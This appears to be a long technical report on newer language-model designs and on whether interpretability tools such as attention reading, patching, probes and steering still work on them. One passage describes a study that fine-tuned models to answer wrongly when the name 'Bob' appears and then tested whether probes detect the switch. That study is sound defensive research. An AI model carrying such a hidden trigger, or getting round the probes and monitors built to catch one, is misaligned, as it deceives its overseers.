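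Sun thought these problems were solvable and said MiniMax was still working on more efficient attention. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, objected to online commentators who had concluded from the post that efficient attention had no future. His team was building hybrids, so he had a stake in the argument, but his reading of Sun is fair.

The Kimi results are the main evidence in favour of hybrids. In the same month that M2 was released, Zhang and colleagues reported that a 48-billion-parameter hybrid compared favourably with full attention. K3, a later hybrid with about twelve times as many parameters as M2, could compete with the best models. Finding out whether the recurrent layers weakened K3's multi-hop reasoning would require comparing it with an attention-only model of the same size and training.

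MiniMax had also tried to convert a full-attention model to windowed attention by training it further, but the model's performance fell noticeably as texts got longer. The team's explanation was that induction heads, and retrieval heads that fetch information from far back in the text, had formed early in training and barely adapted afterwards. Leaving those heads with full attention would have helped, but the researchers saw no practical way to find them all. This explanation does not cover the older hybrid's trouble with reasoning.

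IBM may also have partly reversed its move to recurrent layers. Raschka lists IBM's Granite 4.1 30B without recurrent layers, whereas Granite 4.0 H-Small relied mostly on Mamba-2.

### Sparse attention

In 2026, MiniMax replaced full attention with sparse attention in M3 rather than returning to recurrent layers. MiniMax says that at a million tokens of context, M3 processes prompts nine times as fast as M2, generates text 15 times as fast and uses a twentieth of the computation per token.

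The most common version of the technique, which K3.1 Pro uses in its attention layers, comes from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. A small component called an indexer rates the earlier tokens and selects the highest-rated ones for each query. If T_t is the set selected for position t, the output of a head, again ignoring the scaling of the scores, is

o_t = Σ_(i∈T_t) exp(q_tᵀk_i) v_i / Σ_(i∈T_t) exp(q_tᵀk_i)

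This is ordinary softmax attention summed over fewer tokens. Sparse attention of this kind saves a lot of arithmetic but little memory, because the layer still stores the tokens it didn't select. The indexer also has to score the earlier tokens, and six models in Raschka's gallery reduce that work by reusing one layer's selection in other layers.

DeepSeek V4 also reduces memory use by compressing the cache. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, one of its two kinds of attention layer reduces the number of cached entries to a quarter by pooling them. According to DeepSeek figures cited by Raschka, V4-Pro at a million tokens needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that the previous model, V3.2, needed. However, the model has only a compressed version of older text. Hugging Face calls this mixture of layers "hybrid attention", though the model has no recurrent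 layers.

Raschka's figures for recent models show how much the cache varies. A cache that uses one kibibyte (1,024 bytes) per token reaches one gibibyte at 1,048,576 tokens, so the last column also gives the approximate cache size in gibibytes for a context of that length.

| Model | Released | Layers | Cache per token, KiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1-Flash | October 2026 | Sparse attention | 120 |
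| Tencent Hy4 | November 2026 | Sparse attention | 93 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Recurrent and sparse attention | 33 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | October 2026 | Recurrent and full attention | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Compressed and windowed attention | 3.1 |

The DeepSeek model's cache grows more slowly with the text than that of any hybrid among the 31 recent models, so developers can keep memory use low in long contexts without recurrent layers. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in size and much else, and DeepSeek's figure covers only the part of the cache that grows with the text.

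Some developers use both sparse attention and recurrent layers. Z.ai used sparse attention in GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, then added recurrent layers in GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, counts 34 recurrent (KDA) layers and 11 sparse-attention layers in the model. Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes it as the first open frontier model to combine the two approaches. Three months later, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.4, which has no recurrent layers. It runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for each token, a design some developers call recurrent, but these are attention layers and don't compress earlier text into a fixed-size state.

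### Bets on the transformer

Machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public wager on whether transformers will keep their lead. According to the proposition reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027.

On Manifold, a forecasting site where people trade with play money, the price implied a 56 percent chance for Frankle's side on August 17, 2025, and 64 percent on April 19, 2026, the latest price available for this report. Forecasters on Metaculus were much more confident, putting *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) at 98 percent on November 22, 2025, though only 19 people had taken part. All these forecasts predate K3.

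The gap between the sites may be partly due to uncertainty about what "Transformer-like" means. When a trader on Manifold asked about hybrids such as Jamba, another answered that they would probably qualify if the added parts were not themselves breakthroughs. A trader who had spoken to Rush reported that mixture-of-experts models count if the experts are transformers. Neither answer makes clear whether K3, in which 69 of 93 layers are recurrent, would count. If it does, Frankle could win even if hybrids completely replaced pure transformers. If a closed model leads the benchmarks on the day the bet is decided, he and Rush may be unable to check its layers.

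Other markets have tried to define the term:

- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counted any model "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications". A new design had to differ from transformers as much as transformers differ from older recurrent networks. The price was 97 percent on December 14, 2025.
- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* concerns artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities. To qualify as a transformer, a model must use attention for most of the mixing between tokens, and linear attention counts. The price was 44 percent on February 23, 2026.
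- Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* also covers images and other data. It gave a 15 percent chance on April 19, 2026, but had only six traders.

K3 would pass the second test because KDA is a form of linear attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super is harder to judge because its Mamba-2 layers work much like linear attention, so whether it passes could depend on what the layers' designers called them. A high price in any of these markets is therefore weak evidence that future models will have softmax attention in every layer.

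### How far each design had come by December 2026

The table gives an example and its date for each stage, but the example may not be the earliest. "None known" applies only to models whose developers have disclosed the design.

| Design | Research | Open weights | Paid service | Frontier flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Simplified masked diffusion, 2024 | LLaDA, February 2025 | Mercury, 2025 | None known |
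| Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet with attention, 2024 | Jamba, March 2024 | Qwen3.5-Plus, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Attention-free | Mamba, 2023 | Falcon Mamba, August 2024 | None known at significant scale | None known |

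## Which interpretability findings depend on attention, and which on left-to-right writing?

The argument that today's interpretability research will become obsolete has three premises:

- New designs will run the AI systems that matter most.
- Present findings depend on properties that the new designs lack.
- Redoing the work on the new designs will take longer than there is time for.

The argument fails if any of these is false. The record of releases doesn't show whether new designs will take over, because closed developers disclose so little. Whether researchers could redo the work in time depends largely on its cost. It is easier to check whether findings depend on the old design, because the assumptions behind each tool are known, and they differ a good deal between tools. For example, a tool that reads attention weights may fail on Mamba, which has none, and still work on LLaDA, which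 has them in every layer.

### Tools that read attention

Attention patterns, the weights that show how much each position draws on the others, are the easiest part of a transformer to read. Researchers use them to recognise induction heads. This method assumes that a layer computes a separate weight for each position, and that these weights reveal what the head is doing.

Attention weights can mislead even in transformers. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. Two-layer networks with at least 97 percent accuracy typically did not attend to the last bracket still open, although the textbook way to handle such strings is to keep track of that bracket. Their attention patterns varied widely. The group also proved that a network can solve the task with uniform attention, from which a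 reader can learn nothing about the brackets.

Recurrent layers compute no attention weights, but a researcher can derive something similar. Unrolling the update rule of Gated DeltaNet turns its output into a weighted sum of past values:

o_t = Σ_(i≤t) w_(t,i) v_i

w_(t,i) = β_i k_iᵀ A_(i+1) ⋯ A_t q_t, with A_j = α_j (I − β_j k_j k_jᵀ)

In the earlier example, the delta rule stored Anna's room (5) and then Anne's (2) under similar keys. A query for Anna gives her own entry an implied weight of 0.64 and Anne's a weight of 0.60, so the layer returns 0.64 × 5 + 0.60 × 2 = 4.4 instead of 5. Implied weights don't have to sum to one, and they can be negative. They also depend on what the layer read between the entry and the query. Anna's entry had a weight of 1 until the layer read Anne's sentence. In softmax attention, the score between a query and a key is the same whatever lies between them.

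This also weakens the separation that Elhage and colleagues found between where a head takes information from and what it takes. Gated DeltaNet still has queries, keys and values, so a researcher can ask which keys match a query and what content goes with them. But W_Q and W_K alone no longer determine where the information comes from, because the gates and the intervening keys also affect it.

Attribution graphs depend on attention in another way. An attribution graph diagrams the computation behind one output, with features as nodes and the influence of one feature on another as edges. Anthropic's researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, which makes the influence through attention linear. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes what this leaves out. When a text has mentioned "Aunt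 Sally" and breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed features for "Sally" directly influencing the output, but it couldn't show why the model had attended to that word.

To explain the attention itself, the group wrote the residual vectors at both positions as sums of SAE features. The score between the two positions then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

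score = Σ_(a,b) z_a z_b (d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_b) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here a indexes the features at the query position and b those at the key position, z is a feature's strength, and d is its direction. The largest terms suggested that the heads attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. The group then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. Haiku stopped copying the name and predicted common aunt names instead.

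A researcher could hold the implied weights of a recurrent layer fixed in the same way, but explaining them would take more work. If one later token j has changed the state and nothing has faded, the implied weight of entry i is

β_i [k_iᵀq_t − β_j (k_iᵀk_j)(k_jᵀq_t)]

The last term involves three positions, so pairs of features can no longer describe it. Each further token doubles the number of terms, so there are about a million after 20 tokens. A practical method would need a way to find the few that matter.

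Hybrids keep some attention layers, where these tools still apply. Kimi K3's 24 attention layers suit the tools better than those of most transformers in one respect. Kamath and colleagues warn that rotary position encoding adds information to the attention scores that isn't in the residual stream, and Raschka notes that K3 uses no position encoding. But studying only those 24 layers would miss whatever information the other 69 carry from one position to another.

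### Tools that need a sum, a location or a vector

The logit lens and a related method, direct logit attribution, rely on the residual stream being a sum. Write the final residual vector as v_0 + v_1 + … + v_L, with v_0 for the token's original vector and the rest for the outputs added to it. If u is the row of the output matrix for "Sally", then, leaving aside the final rescaling, the logit of "Sally" is

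uᵀv_0 + uᵀv_1 + … + uᵀv_L

Each term is the direct contribution of one part of the network. The calculation doesn't depend on how that part produced its output, so it works just as well with recurrent layers, provided the network still adds the parts' outputs together.

Causal tracing uses activation patching to find where a model stores information. A researcher corrupts part of the prompt, for instance by adding noise to a person's name, so that the model no longer gives the right fact about that person. The researcher then puts back the original activation at one position and layer at a time and records where this restores the right answer. This works best when information about a word stays in places specific to that word, which in a transformer are the residual vectors at its position and its entries in the KV cache.

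A recurrent model also has a residual vector at each position, which a researcher can swap as in a transformer. But the recurrent layer's memory isn't separated by position, so swapping a head's state replaces everything it has stored from all earlier tokens.

Editing one token's contribution also has side effects. In the room example, the layer wrote a correction of −1 under Anne's key to compensate for Anna's entry. If a researcher changed Anna's room from 5 to 9 without updating that correction, the state would return 4.4 as Anne's room. In softmax attention, changing Anna's cache entry doesn't affect Anne's entry in that layer.

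Probes, steering vectors and SAEs need only a vector of activations, which every model discussed so far has. Researchers studied such vectors before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues mention work from 2015 and 2016 that found individual neurons in recurrent networks tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length. A particular probe or SAE dictionary has to be retrained for a new architecture, but it would also have to be retrained for a new transformer.

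### When the same position is computed many times

Because of the causal mask, running an autoregressive transformer once over a finished text reproduces the computations it performed while writing that text. A researcher can therefore save a conversation as plain text and run every interpretability tool on it later.

To study how a diffusion model produced a particular word, a researcher has to save the partly written text at every pass, because the finished text doesn't contain enough information. When the model generated "The keys are on the table" in three passes, the network received a mask in place of "keys" in the first two and the word itself in the third. Running the network on the complete sentence doesn't reproduce the activations from any of those passes, because some words were still masked in each one. For DiffusionGemma, the researcher also has to save the vectors that the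 model carries from one pass to the next.

Block diffusion can mislead researchers here. After DiffusionGemma finishes each block, it runs an extra pass over the text. The activations from this pass look like those of an ordinary transformer, and the usual tools will run on them, but the model computes them after it has already chosen the words.

The passes also add a dimension to causal tracing. A 32-layer model writing 256 tokens has 32 × 256 = 8,192 combinations of layer and position to test, and 12 passes raise that to 98,304. Restoring an activation in one pass may have no effect, because the model corrects the token in the next pass. It may also change everything that follows if the sampler keeps a different word. Because the sampler is outside the network, a circuit can explain why the network gave "keys" a probability of 0.60, but not by itself why the sampler didn't keep that word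 until the second pass.

Researchers also rely on left-to-right writing when they choose where to measure a model. Under a causal mask, only the last token of a prompt can attend to the whole prompt, so researchers often attach probes there. They also use the prediction at that position to measure behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" or "no" to a malicious request. A diffusion model predicts many positions at once and may fill in the middle of its answer before the first word. Researchers then have to choose which positions and passes count as the model's decision, and different choices could give different results.

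The verdicts below follow from how the layers and samplers work. They don't show how well a tool performs in practice.

| Tool | Survives replaced attention | Survives parallel writing | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading attention patterns | No, except in a hybrid's attention layers | Yes | Derive implied weights for recurrent layers; read a separate pattern for each diffusion pass |
| Query–key and output–value decomposition | In part | Yes | Include the gates and the tokens in between |
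| Attribution graphs with attention held fixed | In part | Within one pass | Hold implied weights fixed; connect passes through the sampler's choices |
| Logit lens and direct logit attribution | Yes, if layers still add to one sum | Yes | Choose a position and a pass instead of reading the next token |
| Causal tracing by position | In part | In part | Patch recurrent states too; test each pass separately |
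| Probes, steering vectors and SAEs | Yes | Yes | Retrain them; check that they work across passes |

Even the last row carries a risk because, as Barez and colleagues note, monitors and steering vectors can degrade badly when inputs differ from those used to build them. A diffusion model's input is mostly masks or random tokens on the first pass and nearly finished text on the last, so a probe trained on one pass may fail on the other.

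### Attention Residuals

Some changes other than recurrent layers and diffusion also interfere with these tools. In a mixture-of-experts model, patching one activation can change which experts later layers use. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of the patched activation alone. Gemma 4 has this problem although it is an autoregressive transformer.

Kimi K3 goes further and changes the residual stream. In an ordinary stream, every earlier output counts equally, so each layer's share of the total shrinks as the network gets deeper. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, replaces the sum with a weighted average that differs from layer to layer:

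h_l = Σ_(i<l) a_(i→l) v_i

a_(i→l) = exp(w_lᵀ v̂_i) / Σ_(j<l) exp(w_lᵀ v̂_j)

Here h_l is the input to layer l, v_i is an earlier output, v̂_i is that output rescaled to a standard size, and w_l is a learned vector for layer l. In the report, attention and feed-forward parts count as separate layers. The weights vary from token to token because the outputs do, even though w_l is the same for every token.

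Suppose one layer writes a feature with strength 10 and another erases it by writing −10. In an ordinary residual stream, no later layer receives the feature. With Attention Residuals, a later layer that gives the two outputs weights of 0.6 and 0.2 receives the feature at strength 4, while a layer that weights them equally receives none of it. Each layer gets its own mixture, so researchers can no longer describe the contents of a single residual stream at a given depth.

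K3 uses a version that needs fewer computing resources and groups layers into blocks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Within a block, the layers' outputs are added in the usual way. Each layer then takes a weighted average of the token's original vector, the totals of finished blocks and the running total of its own block. In Moonshot's 48-billion-parameter test, 54 layers formed nine blocks of six, so the ordinary sum covered six layers at a time.

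The final output is also a weighted average. Direct logit attribution still works for a single token if the researcher records the weights and holds them fixed, since the logit is then the sum of a_i uᵀv_i over the blocks. But this doesn't explain why one block got more weight than another, much as fixing the attention patterns didn't explain why Haiku attended to "Sally". The logit lens is harder to adapt because the vector that enters a middle layer is a mixture suited to that layer, and the output matrix needs a different one. A researcher could apply the output's weights to the blocks finished so far, but would have to test whether the resulting predictions are meaningful.

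Patching also takes more work. In an ordinary transformer, replacing the residual vector at one position and depth replaces everything that later layers at that position can get from earlier ones through the residual stream. With Attention Residuals, later layers can also read stored block totals directly, so a researcher would have to replace those too.

In return, researchers get a new set of weights to read. *Attention Residuals* plots them for a small model and finds that each layer relies most on the output just before it, that the token's original vector keeps some weight throughout, and that a few layers reach far back. In an ordinary residual stream, researchers would need further analysis to see such skips. These weights are harder to interpret than attention between words. A person can read the word that a head attends to, but "layer 15 draws on block 2" explains little to someone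 who doesn't know what block 2 computes. The warning from Wen and colleagues about reading weights in isolation also applies here.

Developers have good reasons to adopt the method anyway. Moonshot trained two 48-billion-parameter models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary residuals and one with the block version. The block version scored higher on 14 of 15 tests and tied on the other. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 44.4, compared with 36.9 for the ordinary model. According to the report, the block version adds less than 4 percent overhead in training and less than 2 percent in use.

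Letting the weights differ between layers but not between tokens might preserve more of the old tools, because researchers could work out each block's share of the output once for the whole model. In a smaller test, this version had a loss of 1.749, compared with 1.766 for ordinary residuals and 1.737 for Attention Residuals, so it kept more than half of the gain. The evidence that fixed weights help is thin, however, because DenseFormer, an older method that also uses them, gained nothing in the same comparison.

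Moonshot is not the only developer to change the residual stream. DeepSeek V4 carries several streams in parallel and mixes them with learned weights, and Raschka reports that GLM-5.3-Flash has four. DeepSeek V4 has no recurrent layers and writes from left to right, so counting hybrid and diffusion models would miss this change. Practising on Kimi Linear, K3's smaller predecessor, may not help either, because its released version still uses ordinary addition, as Raschka notes in a page also titled *Attention Residuals*.

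*Attention Residuals* compares the ordinary residual stream to a recurrent network, because the stream compresses the outputs of all earlier layers into one vector, just as a recurrent layer compresses earlier tokens into one state. Most of K3's layers compress earlier tokens in this way instead of keeping them separate as a transformer does, but K3 keeps the outputs of earlier layers separate instead of combining them. Researchers had built interpretability tools around how transformers handle both tokens and layer outputs.

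### Do the methods have analogues?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, agrees that it would be a problem if a successor to the transformer made interpretability research obsolete, but he doesn't worry about it much, because some methods are model-agnostic and others have close analogues for other architectures. His example is ROME, a technique for changing a single fact in a model. It uses causal tracing to find where the model recalls the fact, then adds a small correction, a rank-one matrix, to the weights there. Casper considers ROME itself specific to transformers, but causal tracing and rank-one editing more general.

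The table mostly supports his view. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs are model-agnostic in his sense, and the implied weights of a recurrent layer are closely analogous to an attention pattern. Barez and colleagues also support his example, reporting that researchers have adapted knowledge editing to state-space models such as Mamba and RWKV. They report the same for steering vectors, circuit analysis and the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction at each layer.

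They are more guarded, though, saying that these adaptations had "varying success" and listing open questions that an analogue doesn't settle, such as how a recurrent state stores information and how to trace a cause through repeated updates. They are most doubtful about diffusion language models. The adaptations they list are for state-space and vision-language models, and they conclude that many existing techniques and insights don't apply directly to diffusion models and that mechanistic understanding of these models is still lacking. This is a little surprising, because the table shows that more of the tools carry over to diffusion models than to recurrent layers. But a researcher can run a tool on LLaDA without changing the tool's code and still be unsure which pass to examine or what to measure.

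Casper's reply also concerns methods, while the premise is about findings. Activation patching, for example, could work perfectly on a recurrent model and show that the model lacks the induction circuit, the best-known result the method has produced in transformers. Barez and colleagues cite early theoretical work suggesting that several findings about transformers reflect more general properties of neural networks, but they say researchers still have to separate those from the findings that depend on architecture.

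## What happens when transformer tools are used on recurrent and hybrid models?

Researchers have tried many transformer tools on purely recurrent models, and most work, though some have weaker effects than on transformers. Hybrids are harder to study because, although the tools run, a researcher who tests one layer at a time or looks only at the attention layers can reach the wrong conclusion about how the model finds an answer.

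### Steering, lenses and probes

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its fairest comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset.

The group began with steering vectors for seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and refusal. They recorded the residual stream at the answer letter of two-choice questions. They subtracted the average for answers that didn't show the behaviour from the average for answers that did, and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran.

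The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for BTLM. Sycophancy changed very little in either. Among the larger models, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably, since a bigger multiplier didn't always have a bigger effect on Llama 2. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they slightly overstate the effect for both designs.

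Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because the state holds all of the model's memory in one place. They therefore computed the same kind of difference for the state. Adding it changed the models' behaviour, but using both vectors together worked only slightly better than using one, perhaps because steering the residual stream already alters the state. In one demonstration, they took the difference between RWKV's states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state once, just before the model's reply, whereas ordinary steering adds the vector at every token the model writes. The model then replied in French with a story about dogs.

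The tuned lens also carried over, giving better predictions than the plain logit lens at every layer and improving with depth as it does in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, it returned the current token instead of predicting the next one. The group attributed this to Mamba using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which is unrelated to recurrence.

For the third test, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to give wrong answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and right answers when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", to see whether the probes could still identify the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. The scores below are averages over eleven tasks. A score of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means the probe ranks every true example above every false one.

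| Probing method | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The paper's main table gives BTLM 0.52 in the third row, but the eleven scores in the appendix average 0.71, so 0.52 is probably a misprint. Mamba's lead is therefore small throughout. The scores behind these averages vary widely. Logistic regression on Mamba scored 0.97 on sentiment but no better than chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. A detector meant to flag when the model had switched to its "Bob" behaviour scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

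These results agree with the earlier conclusions about probes, steering vectors and the logit lens, but Paulo and colleagues did not look for circuits.

### Facts, circuits and hidden attention in Mamba

Patching and ablation don't require attention heads, so they can be used on Mamba. In *Locating and editing factual associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) extended the patching experiments that locate facts in transformers to Mamba. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used ablations to follow information through Mamba's layers during indirect-object identification, a standard exercise in circuit research. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", so it has to notice which name occurs twice and choose the other.

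Patching can show that information about Mary has reached the last word, but it doesn't give a readable map of which earlier words a layer draws on. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf supplied one in *The hidden attention of Mamba models* by rewriting Mamba's update as a weighted sum over past tokens, much like the implied weights of Gated DeltaNet. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, restate the weight that position t puts on an earlier position s:

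α_(t,s) = Σ_m C_t^(m) · exp(a_m Σ_(k=s+1…t) Δ_k^(m)) · Δ_s^(m) B_s^(m)

The sum runs over the entries m of the state. The product Δ_s B_s is how strongly the layer writes token s into an entry, and C_t is how strongly it reads that entry at position t. The exponential is the fraction of what was written at s that remains at t. Since a_m is negative and every Δ is positive, each new token shrinks what was there before. If a_m is −1, 20 tokens with a Δ of 0.05 each leave 37 percent, while a single token with a Δ of 3 leaves 5 percent.

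The Mamba version is simpler than the Gated DeltaNet version because a later token only fades an older entry. In Gated DeltaNet, a later token can also change which query would retrieve that entry. The weights don't sum to one in either model.

### How a hybrid looks something up

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) traced hybrids' better recall than purely recurrent models to a few heads that work in two steps, which they call Gather-and-Aggregate. The first step condenses information from a stretch of text, and the second collects the condensed pieces and passes on the relevant information. They found that in hybrids, the attention layers do the collecting.

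Researchers can't explain retrieval in a hybrid by studying only its attention layers. An attention head needs a query before it can look anything up, and Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrent layers build that query in the hybrids they studied.

The group gives the model a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asks about one of them. They fill in the start of the reply, "The value of mango is", so that the next token has to be the answer. They used three wordings with 100 prompts each and studied four models in detail: two sizes of Qwen3.5, which has Gated DeltaNet layers, and two of Granite 4.0, which has Mamba-2 layers. Each model answered at least 99 percent of the prompts correctly in the basic wording.

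They first cut Qwen3.5-9B short after each of its 32 layers and read off an answer. With fewer than 20 layers, the model did no better than guessing among the eight values. When they included layer 19 (counting from 0), an attention layer, accuracy jumped to two-thirds of the way from guessing to the full model's level. They call this layer the reader. General knowledge, by contrast, improved gradually with depth.

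Every attention layer in Qwen3.5 follows a block of three recurrent layers. The group tested each block in two ways.

Removal, a form of ablation, sets the output of a block's recurrent layers to zero at every position and leaves the feed-forward parts unchanged. For transplant, a form of activation patching, the group runs two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". They copy a block's recurrent output at the last position of the banana prompt into the same place in the ginger prompt. If the model then gives banana's value, the block's output determined what the model looked up.

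| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Answers changed by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–2 ("Encode") | 1% | 0% |
| Layers 16–18 ("Address") | 100% | 99% |

Transplanting the Address block's output changed the answer in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the wording, even though the dictionary and question in the receiving prompt stayed the same. No other block had any effect. In the other three models, transplanting changed the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases, though in the larger Granite model two blocks had to be transplanted together.

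### Why removal alone would have misled

A researcher who had only removed blocks would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They would have placed the lookup in the first block, because removing it destroys retrieval, and judged the Address block dispensable, because accuracy stays at 100 percent without it.

In this task, the first block keeps each token recognisable to later layers. When the group replaced it with a single linear map applied to each token separately, which can't move information between positions, retrieval stayed at 100 percent. The same replacement raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block does more than this in normal use.

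Removing the Address block cuts the share of the reader's attention on the right dictionary entry from 83 to 6 percent. Attention layers 23 and 27 then recover the answer, so the damage doesn't show up in accuracy. It does show up in a finer measure, the gap between the logits of the right value and a wrong one, which falls from 23.8 to 11.6. The smallest Qwen3.5 model has no such backup, and removing the block cuts its accuracy to 13 percent.

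Testing layers one at a time would also have missed the effect in both Qwen models, where transplanting any one of the block's three layers changed no answers but transplanting all three changed 99 percent. In one Granite model, however, a single layer accounted for most of the effect.

Zeng and colleagues then tested what the Address block contributes to the match between query and keys. They recomputed the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block, and the other taken from a normal run. The reader picked the right entry in only about half of the prompts when the query came from the run without the block, but in all of them when the keys did.

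The information about which word to look up is stored in the block's recurrent state. The group ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the three layers' states from one to the other, and let the receiving model process its own last token. This changed 99 percent of the answers. Copying the states of the first block, or of the block just before the Address block, changed no answers, and neither did swapping the Address block's input at the last position.

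For one small case, this answers how a recurrent state stores information, which is one of the open questions Barez and colleagues list. Swapping the whole state was safe because the two prompts differed only in the word the question was about, so nothing else in the state changed.

### A Qwen block inside Granite

Qwen3.5 and Granite come from different companies and use different recurrent layers, so the group tried moving the Address block between them. The models represent text differently, so the group fitted linear maps to translate one model's activations into the other's, without changing either model's own weights.

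The table gives retrieval accuracy when the group removed the receiving model's Address block and put something else in its place.

| Donor and receiver | Nothing | A linear map | Donor block with recurrent output set to zero | Donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite 1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
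| Granite 7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

Fitting a map is a kind of training, so a map could in principle have learned to do the block's job. The two middle columns show that the map alone doesn't come close to doing that job.

The last row shows a partial failure. The group cut Qwen3.5-9B off after its reader so that later layers could not repair the answer. The intact model scores 75 percent at that point, but two Granite blocks run one after the other brought the score to only 46 percent. Granite 7B spreads the work over two blocks with an attention layer between them, and the group suggests this arrangement is harder to move.

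Even so, three of the four swaps worked. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 update their states by different rules, and two companies trained these models separately, yet the blocks do the same job in a form that a linear map can translate. This evidence covers only two hybrids and doesn't show whether a transformer builds its queries in a similar way. For the wider comparison, researchers have matched features between Mamba and transformers.

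### Larger models and more realistic tasks

The group repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3.5. The percentages appear to be averages over the three wordings.

| Model | Recurrent and attention layers | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Answers changed by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 18 and 6 | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 18 and 6 | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 24 and 8 | 1 | 94% | 70% |
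| 9B | 24 and 8 | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 48 and 16 | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B, mixture of experts | 30 and 10 | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block guides three readers because the first reader's result influences the later ones. In the two largest models, each block guides its own readers, and no single transplant changes the answer. A researcher who tested the 27B model one block at a time, with either method, would find no sign that recurrent layers determine what is retrieved.

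Size can't be the whole explanation, because removing the Address blocks does no harm to the 27B model but cuts the 35B model to 34 percent. The 35B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison to future work. Kimi K3 is also a mixture of experts, so it would be useful to know which pattern it follows.

The task is also very easy to analyse. Keys and values are single tokens from lists of about 20 words each. The question always comes after the dictionary and names its key exactly. The group chose this design because the interventions need pairs of prompts that differ by only one word, and because standard benchmarks mix retrieval with knowledge and reasoning. But a user who asks about a contract may describe a clause without using any of its words, and the model may have to combine several passages. MiniMax said its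 large hybrid handled this kind of multi-hop question badly. The experiments don't show how a hybrid builds its query for such questions, or whether it builds only one.

### What the cache recalls and the state controls

Two months earlier, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had studied the same division of labour in a different way in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They split each prompt into a context and a question. After the model had processed the context, they deleted either its KV cache or its recurrent state and then gave it the question.

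Two of the four tasks required an exact item from the context, such as the value for a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries. In the other two, the context either told the model to answer only in a certain language or described a persona such as a pirate, and the question that followed was neutral. The table gives scores out of 1 for three of the tasks, first with only the cache kept and then with only the state kept.

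| Model | Dictionary: cache, state | Language: cache, state | Persona: cache, state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.70 | 0.14, 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.99, 0.00 | 0.08, 0.83 | 0.31, 0.66 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 0.94, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.77 | 0.14, 0.80 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 0.99, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.72 | 0.08, 0.94 |
| Falcon-H1 3B | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.79 | 0.06, 0.28 |
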